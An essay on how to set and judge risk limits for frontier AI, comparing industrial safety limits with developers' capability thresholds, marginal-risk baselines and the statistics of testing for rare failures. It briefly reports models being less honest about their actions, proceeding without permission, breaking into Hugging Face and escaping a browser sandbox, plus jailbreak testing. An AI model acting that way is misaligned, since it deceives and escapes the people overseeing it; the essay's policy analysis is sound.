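Adding up the risks can also mislead. If every estimate is right, the ten single-model developers can expect one event every 500 years between them, whether or not the events are independent. But each developer may have made its estimate as if its model were the only one available. An attacker who could use any of the ten models would then be counted ten times in the sum. If the developers instead share a weakness, such as one trick that defeats all their safeguards, the events will tend to happen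 together, so bad years will be fewer but worse.

There are two other reasons to be careful about applying the industrial limit to AI. First, the people who live near one chemical plant mostly don't live near the other 1,400, whereas a pandemic could reach the same people whichever model had helped to start it. Second, the population around a plant limits how many people an accident can kill, so "50 or more" deaths covers a fairly narrow range for a plant, but for AI it covers everything from a poisoning to human extinction.

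The scaled limit partly addresses the second problem. In the previous section's invented example of a biology filter, the high-volume case left a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The scaled limit is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%, so that risk would be 1,000 times too high. The low-volume case, at 0.0002%, would be within the limit.

Limits on individual risk suit frontier AI even less well. HSE's maximum for the public is a 1-in-10,000 risk of death per year. If AI posed that risk to all eight billion people in the world, it would kill an average of 800,000 a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million would mean 8,000 deaths a year. HSE recognises that the total risk across a population may be unacceptable even when the average risk to each person is low.

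### Proposals for AI and attempts to estimate the risk

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe AI risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk or by other measures. The companies that had already published thresholds had used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

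Koessler and colleagues proposed that developers also set explicit limits on risk. In their template, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points, with both amounts left unspecified. Buhl and colleagues gave a specific illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which is 100 times stricter than the scaled British limit.

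Anyone who fills in the template has to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so some attacks would fall outside it. They also suggest counting only direct effects, which would include harm that criminals cause with a model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. The area covered probably has to be the whole world, since developers sell their services globally.

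They recommend using risk limits mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A developer would first choose the limit, then model how a particular ability could lead to harm, and finally work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. For now, they would let risk limits inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

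Such estimates need a risk model, which breaks a harm down into the steps that lead to it. Nuclear engineers work backwards from an accident to its possible causes and forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues describe an AI example in which criminals target small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI could collect employees' email addresses, write the ransomware and draft convincing messages. Each step would then take less skill and time, so criminals could attempt more attacks and succeed more often.

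In 2025, researchers quantified nine cybersecurity risk models of this kind. They chose representative scenarios, divided each into a sequence of events, and established figures for what would happen without AI. They then used AI systems' scores on standard tests to help estimate how much AI would change each figure, and combined the figures statistically into an overall estimate.

Every stage of a risk estimate is uncertain. A test score may poorly predict how much a model can help a criminal, and nine scenarios may not include the most damaging one. If an estimate is the product of five numbers and each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 243 in either direction. A factor of about 12 is more typical if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. But a single mistaken belief about AI's abilities could easily push all five numbers the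 same way.

Cybersecurity is also one of the easier areas in which to estimate risk, because attacks are common and analysts can study how they unfold. Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control. Estimates of that risk have to rest largely on experts' judgement.

### Whether numbers mislead when data are absent

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Developers also have a reason to produce low estimates if a high one would block a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors could estimate each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, so that it would be harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

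Nuclear regulators had a similar argument. The American advisory committee admitted in 1979 that decisions would often rest mainly or entirely on engineering judgement, but thought numerical goals would be useful yardsticks for it. In Britain, some experts believed that risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public. The Health and Safety Executive replied in 1992 that people were concerned about industrial risks and ought to have an accurate account of them.

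Another reply is that companies already accept risks implicitly when they release models, and a stated limit at least lets other people object. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at the results and then decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

An uncertain risk estimate is still useful if its whole range falls on one side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. These estimates don't show whether the model complies, and quoting a single figure from the middle would be misleading. But if even the lowest estimate is 1 in 10,000, the model fails, however wide the range is. Rough numbers are therefore often good enough to reject a system, while approving one takes much better evidence. Planners who deal with climate and disaster risks sometimes test each option against many possible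 futures instead of relying on one estimate, but this approach is largely untested for frontier AI.

### Whether benefits can offset a catastrophe

Electricity kills people every year, but it also heats homes and runs life-support machines, and HSE counts these benefits in its favour. Similarly, if an AI model would speed up the development of medicines, delaying its release could lead to deaths, and a limit that ignored those deaths would be too strict. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators can set a looser limit when the benefits are larger.

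In HSE's framework, benefits can justify a risk in the middle band but not normally one in the top band. HSE objects that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper bound on risk, and it believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood".

How much risk from AI is acceptable depends largely on whether people could get the benefits in a less dangerous way. A drug discovery model might still provide most of its benefits if access were restricted or release were delayed by a year. The right comparison is then between the extra benefit of immediate, open release and the extra risk. A developer overstates its case if it counts every future medicine as a benefit of releasing the model now. If there is no safer way to get the benefits, disagreement over whether to accept the risk is about values, and better estimates won't resolve it.

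### Whether extinction needs its own rule

Extending the British limit to the death of all eight billion people gives a maximum probability of 1 in 800 billion per year. Nobody could show that an AI system meets that limit. The calculation also treats extinction as a very large accident, although extinction would leave no survivors to learn from the mistake and no later generations. HSE lists irreversible effects on future generations among the harms that regulators have no generally agreed way to weigh.

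These are good reasons for a separate rule, but an absolute ban on any extinction risk would be unworkable. Nobody can prove that the risk is zero for any powerful AI system, or for many other technologies. The ban would also forbid an AI system that added a tiny risk of extinction while greatly reducing a larger one, for instance by helping to prevent pandemics.

One alternative is a rule that doesn't depend on a tiny probability. HSE considers banning an activity if its risks are so high and hard to control that no reasonable measure could be trusted to work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, partly on these grounds. A similar rule for AI would forbid systems capable of causing extinction until their developers had controls that others had good reason to trust. People would still disagree about which systems are capable of it and how much evidence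 is enough, but they could discuss the controls without estimating the probability of extinction.

### Who may accept a risk for other people

A rock climber chooses to take a risk, but the victim of a pandemic may never have used the AI model that helped cause it. HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and it is meant to protect each person no matter how much everyone else gains. A developer that considered only total costs and benefits would have no such duty to the people made worse off.

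Requiring every individual's consent would give each person a veto and rule out most industry, including power stations and railways. Governments instead use procedures meant to represent the people affected. The NRC consulted the public on its safety goals, and elected ministers made the decision about Canvey Island. HSE also accepts that society may reject a risk through democratic processes even when experts think the controls are adequate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI, and other researchers have suggested panels that include members of the public.

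Those procedures work within one country. Canvey Island's residents could vote for the Parliament that discussed the risk, but people in Kenya or Peru have no vote in the countries where the main AI developers are based. National approval therefore can't show that the rest of the world has accepted the risk. It is still better than a decision by a company's board, because it gives at least some of the people exposed a say and doesn't leave the choice to those who profit.

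### Adding up unlike risks

A model may pose biological and cyber risks, discriminate against job applicants and make users emotionally dependent on it. Anyone judging its overall risk must decide whether to combine these harms. Expected deaths from different causes are easy to add, but Ziosi and colleagues find no settled way to combine them with violations of rights or a loss of public trust. They also say that developers' safety frameworks usually assess each risk separately and leave the total implicit or ignore it.

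Weighting different harms would allow a single score, but the choice of weights could determine whether the total risk seems acceptable. HSE has found no generally agreed values even for comparing the death of a child with that of an older person, or a death from cancer with one from another cause. A single score also allows trade-offs between harms. Under a principle engineers call "globally at least equivalent", an increase in one risk is acceptable if other risks fall by at least as much. This makes sense when the same people face both risks, but it's much harder to defend when a developer's customers get better protection against fraud while everyone else faces a greater danger of a pandemic.

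Separate limits avoid this trade because a model that exceeds any one of them fails. But they have to become stricter as the list of harms grows, or the total risk will rise. The American space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. That worked because regulators had already identified the three dangers and could measure them in the same unit. AI developers could, in principle, set a combined limit for deaths from biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and keep separate limits for harms that can't be measured in deaths.

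## Capability thresholds and marginal risk as stand-ins for a risk limit

Frontier AI developers mostly don't use numerical risk limits like those for chemical plants and aircraft. Instead, their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they handle severe risks, use a conditional rule: if a model can do X, the company applies safeguards Y or stops.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies such a rule. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help that enables people with only basic technical training to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human intervention once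 someone connects it to the right equipment.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests with cutoff scores chosen in advance. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends what to do, and senior management decides. OpenAI may not release a model rated High to users until its safeguards are good enough. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

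The rule limits risk only if the threshold is in the right place and the safeguards are sufficient for every model above it. Suppose a model exactly at the High threshold would carry a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards, and the required safeguards cut that a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 million. Shortly before models reach Critical, the risk without safeguards might be 1,000 times higher, or 1 in 100. The same safeguards would then leave a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the unguarded risk at the High threshold, where safeguards were first required. OpenAI reviews safeguards for each deployment, so it can catch this, but the reviewers need some idea of how much risk is too much.

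### What the developers allow to remain

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes the key passages of the other companies' safety frameworks from versions published in early 2025.

| Framework | Operative words | What the words apply to |
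|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "sufficiently minimize" | The risk of severe harm from a High or Critical model |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "acceptable levels" | Residual risk after safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "adequate" | The safety case for each threshold that a model has reached |
| Meta, February 2025 | "adequately mitigate" | Significant risks that Meta identifies |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "sufficiently far away" | A threshold that a model has not reached |

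In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to extend its review of safety cases to some large internal deployments and add a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic replaced its policy in 2026.

None of the phrases in the table includes a probability, though OpenAI does quantify severity. Its 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Britain's criterion for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it limits how often such an accident may happen.

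OpenAI's original rule came closer to a limit on residual risk. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that the company scored each model's risk after safeguards on a four-level scale. It could deploy a model only if the score was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. The levels were defined in words, so the rule was imprecise. In 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", which it said had played no part in practice. High and Critical now describe what a model can do before safeguards, and the only test of the safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

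The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards give almost no detail on the level of assurance required, which makes the policy a weak commitment. Two advisory groups could follow the framework, look at the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

The 2026 document adds a useful requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A bounded claim needs those conditions, but OpenAI still doesn't have to state the bound.

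### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had never placed a model at the Critical level before 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit flaws of every severity that are unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

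"Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI's tests had not shown Astra to be below the threshold, not that Astra was above it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical. The phrase also doesn't specify a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold can use it as truthfully as someone who thinks the chance is 90%. It also leaves open how much risk would remain with safeguards in place, because the threshold concerns only the model's capabilities.

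OpenAI says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is cautious because the company has to show that a model is below the threshold, but the protection depends on how hard the testers try, since a company with easy tests could rule out almost any capability.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It was also dealing with a July incident in which another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also said that it needed to go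 beyond its current framework and would revise it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of that framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems that OpenAI was building.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but that result was partly suspect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of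 a well-protected browser and took control of the underlying computer when the browser opened a file.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. It released the model on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers. Its evidence included a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Like the 99% figure for the invented biology filter, this is evidence that the risk fell, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the risk that remains. Astra also has other safeguards to back up its refusals.

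OpenAI found Astra's cybersecurity capability to be Critical but judged the risk, after safeguards, low enough for release. News coverage blurred this difference between capability and risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) said OpenAI had found that Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

### Whether OpenAI halted

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Whether the company complied depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. OpenAI paused a significant part of its work on Astra in August but let some training and testing continue under the new controls. On 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and described what safeguards for such a model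 had to achieve.

In OpenAI's favour, the halt was only meant to last until the safeguards existed, and the company tightened its controls before it was sure it had to. Delaying a major model is also expensive. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, applied them and judged the result itself, all within 25 days of its first warning. Under the framework, OpenAI was also expected to update it before any model reached Critical. The company seems to have released Astra under the old version, after announcing the rewrite but before finishing it.

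About a month after the release, OpenAI cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes press reports that the model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. No capability threshold was involved. A model can become more likely to misbehave without becoming more capable, so a rule based only on capabilities would have missed the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release.

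### Marginal risk and its baselines

Many thresholds are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology counts only the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, and for self-improvement the baseline is how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. A different baseline can change whether a model meets the threshold.

Suppose the yearly chance of a large AI-assisted cyberattack would be 1% with the tools of 2021, is 4% with the models now on the market, and would be 4.4% after a new release. The new model adds 3.4 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools but only 0.4 compared with current models. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, the developer could argue that its own release adds almost nothing.

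Current models are the right baseline for judging what one release will change, because attackers will use whatever is available. A fixed year, such as 2021, is a better baseline for judging how much danger AI has added altogether, but it becomes harder to use over time because fewer people can say what an attacker with only that year's tools could do today.

A moving baseline can let risk grow without limit. In the next example, each developer compares its new model with the latest one on the market, and each new model is allowed to raise the yearly chance of an attack by up to 10% of its current level.

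| New models released | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 10% | 114% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 10% | 359% |
| 24 | 9.8% | 10% | 885% |

No developer has broken the rule, yet the risk is almost ten times what it was. The increase the rule permits has also grown, from 0.1 percentage points for the first model to about 0.9 for the 24th. If six developers each released four models a year, this would take one year.

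Real increases in risk may not compound this regularly. Defenders also use new models, and some releases may lower the risk by helping them fix flaws. But a developer that checks only the change from the latest release can't tell whether total risk is rising or falling, so a marginal test also needs a fixed baseline or a cap on total risk.

### When rivals have weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

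The case for such a clause is reasonable. If attackers can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict controls on OpenAI's model will not stop them. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may also slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Keeping those checks while attackers use another model could leave defenders worse off.

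Several companies can each find that their own model adds no marginal risk, even when their models together raise the total. Suppose ten companies have equally capable models without safeguards, and the yearly chance of an attack is 5% if at least one such model is available and 1% if none is. If one company adds perfect safeguards, attackers switch to the other nine companies' models and the chance stays at 5%. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, although the ten together add four percentage points.

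OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If all developers accepted it, none could undercut the rest. But if even one developer doesn't accept it, each of the others may weaken its safeguards to just above that developer's level. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks if OpenAI applies it after the rival's release has already raised the baseline.

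Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Safeguards judged insufficient one year could therefore be judged sufficient the next because another company has released a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

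For a related reason, Anthropic changed its commitments about pausing. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Collman and colleagues found that by March 2025 Anthropic had dropped the part about planning for a pause but kept the promise to stop development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

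The third version, published in February 2026, no longer contains that general promise. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It lists the steps it will take alone separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also commits to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work.

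Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause would not stop the others. The least careful developers might then set the pace of development, and the company that paused might lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. Anthropic also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not reach the highest levels of security without government help.

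Critics reply that the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on competitors. Under the new conditions, Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead and whether the danger is significant. Chris Painter of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that without fixed triggers the danger could build gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

Much of this disagreement is about what Anthropic would have done under pressure. If it would have abandoned the pause when a rival pulled ahead, the weaker policy is at least more honest, and outsiders can plan around it. If it would have kept its word, the change removed a real limit on the company and may have made similar promises harder to get from others. Anthropic's argument about competitors shows at most that stopping alone might not lower the remaining risk, not that the risk is acceptable.

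### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison so far. It scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

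Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
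| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on searching for unidentified risks, and their measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could weaken standards across the industry. They found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

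These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for commitments without judging their quality and that scoring involves subjective judgement. The scores also depend on the criteria, which follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. A young field will naturally score badly against industries with decades of practice. The 54% figure is more informative because it doesn't depend on that comparison being fair. It shows that a company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors have already put in writing.

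### Measuring ability because risk is hard to measure

In a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who give their own views, examine five frameworks, including OpenAI's from 2023. They complain that none states what level of residual risk the company considers acceptable or how it would estimate that risk. They want developers to estimate the chance of overlooking a dangerous ability, the chance of failing to detect one, and the risk left after every available safeguard. They would accept a framework that set out a process for producing and updating these estimates instead of fixed numbers, even if the first estimates were guesses. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

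They also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone creates superintelligence with today's understanding. One can reject that view and still accept the complaint, because a developer that considers the risk tiny should be even more willing to state its estimate.

The best defence of capability thresholds is that a developer can measure what a model does before releasing it. Staff can repeat a test, run it on two models and let outsiders check the result. OpenAI, for example, had the non-profit SecureBio examine Astra's biological abilities. Risk also depends on attackers and defenders, about whom a developer can learn little in advance. The twelve-framework study gives this defence some support, since even the best practices combined scored lowest on analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development.

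However, ability is harder to measure than this suggests. A test shows what the testers managed to get a model to do, and users may later get it to do more. Collman and colleagues accuse companies of treating such results as an upper bound. OpenAI now explicitly treats a one-time test as a lower bound and says it allows for the uncertainty.

Choosing the test score that should raise concern is harder still. For Critical capability in biology, OpenAI introduced new tests based on unpublished laboratory data and set provisional cutoffs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals. The cutoff was 0.75, and Astra's best score was 0.45. In another, about how mutations change the activity of a human protein, the cutoff was 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40. OpenAI admits that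 setting these cutoffs is difficult, and it considers them alongside other evidence.

The thresholds set on these measured scores are judgements about danger. Nobody knows how much more likely a pandemic becomes when a model's score on the coronavirus test rises from 0.45 to 0.75. Whoever chose 0.75 as a threshold had to decide how much risk was tolerable below it, whether or not they quantified that risk.

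## What testing can show about rare failures

Capability thresholds depend on tests, and so do most claims that a safeguard works. Testing finds common failures easily. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100 requests, a tester who sends 1,000 requests will almost certainly see it. The failures that matter most for catastrophic risk would be far rarer, and a tester could try for years without seeing one.

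### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each request, and that a tester tries n requests picked at random from the kind it will receive in real use. The chance that the tester sees no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

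p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of tests of that length would turn up a failure. After 10,000 clean trials, the model could still fail 3 times in 10,000, which would mean up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a billion uses |
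|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound does not estimate how often the model fails, because a model that never fails would produce the same clean result as one that fails once in a million requests. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the bound for a clean test to about 4.6/n.

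This bound holds only if the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use, and the tester recognises every failure.

Direct testing can't show that an AI model meets the strictest risk limits people have suggested. To show by observation alone that a model meets Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without one.

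### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and they said that costs rarely allowed more than ten copies.

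Some engineers hoped to save time by fixing bugs one at a time, measuring the failure rate after each fix, and extrapolating the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. Butler and Finelli calculated from this trend that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required rate, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All these figures assume that the trend continues.

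Testing for very rare failures usually takes too long, but systems that act rarely and run quickly are an exception. If software handles one input a day in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure at the required rate falls to about 1.3 years. This exception is hard to apply to popular AI models, even though developers can run tests on thousands of machines at once. These models answer an enormous number of requests, so the tolerable failure rate per request is tiny. Someone also has to judge whether each answer was harmful, which can take much longer than producing it.

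Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The 1993 paper looked beyond testing at other kinds of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining them supports stronger claims than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini thought these claims were still too weak to solve the problem of validating such systems.

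### What earlier evidence can add

A test of n trials with no failures provides very little evidence about failure rates far below 1/n. Suppose engineers believe that a system fails either once in a million uses or once in a billion, and they run 10,000 trials without a failure. The chance of that result is 99% at the higher rate and 99.999% at the lower one, so it barely helps them tell which rate is correct. If they were 90% confident in the lower rate before the test, they should be 90.1% confident afterwards, and nearly all of that confidence comes from what they already knew.

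That earlier knowledge can be good evidence. If an almost identical system has handled a million requests without failing, engineers may be able to count those requests as trials, which lowers the bound from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in a million. This is reasonable for a valve with a redesigned handle, but much less clearly so for a new AI model, which has different weights and often new abilities.

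Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. (A model is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended.) One limitation the company lists for its analysis is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### When the analysis is wrong

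Even a correct calculation of a tiny risk depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability if the argument is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model of the problem may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

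P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The first term of the sum is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the calculated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

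Ord and colleagues tested the idea on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists published no probability for this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance below 10^-40 at a conference. Nobody can be that sure an argument has no flaw. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the risk would be one in ten billion, which is still very small but 10^30 times Mangano's figure.

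Nobody knows the last two numbers, so a critic could use the formula to make any activity look dangerous by inventing a high risk for the flawed case. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the formula doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. But it does show that refining the original calculation is pointless once the chance of error dominates, and that a second argument based on different assumptions would be more useful.

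Suppose three million trials of an AI system with no recorded failures support an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate, but there is a 2% chance that the software grading the answers misses an important kind of failure. Suppose also that, if it does, the true rate is 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes 20 in a million to the expected failure rate. Running another billion trials with the same grading software would not change this contribution.

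### Attackers choose their requests

The rule of three assumes that trials resemble real use, but attackers look for the requests most likely to work. Suppose one request in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 10,000 random requests has a 99.9% chance of finding none that do. An attacker who learns from each refusal may find one in an afternoon. Once the attacker publishes it, the failure rate among people who copy it could be close to 100%.

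Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, search for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The UK government reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

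For deliberate attacks, the hours of skilled work needed to find a bypass are more informative than a failure rate. But neither measure gives a probability of harm. Needing several hours may deter a curious student but not a well-funded group, and the time needed may fall when someone invents a better method.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

In a test for a dangerous ability, a clean result means that the model failed the task. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, by the exact version of the rule of three. That bound applies only to the instructions, tools and time that the testers gave the model.

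Computing budgets have a large effect on test results. AISI ran some of its 2026 cybersecurity tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the results under this limit understated what the models could do. AISI had used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and recent models gained the most from larger budgets.

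In a later test, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's warning that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. However, the task was easier than it should have been because a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended and no human defenders were watching the network. The test showed that the models could break into that network, but it did not establish an upper limit on their ability or a success rate against real companies.

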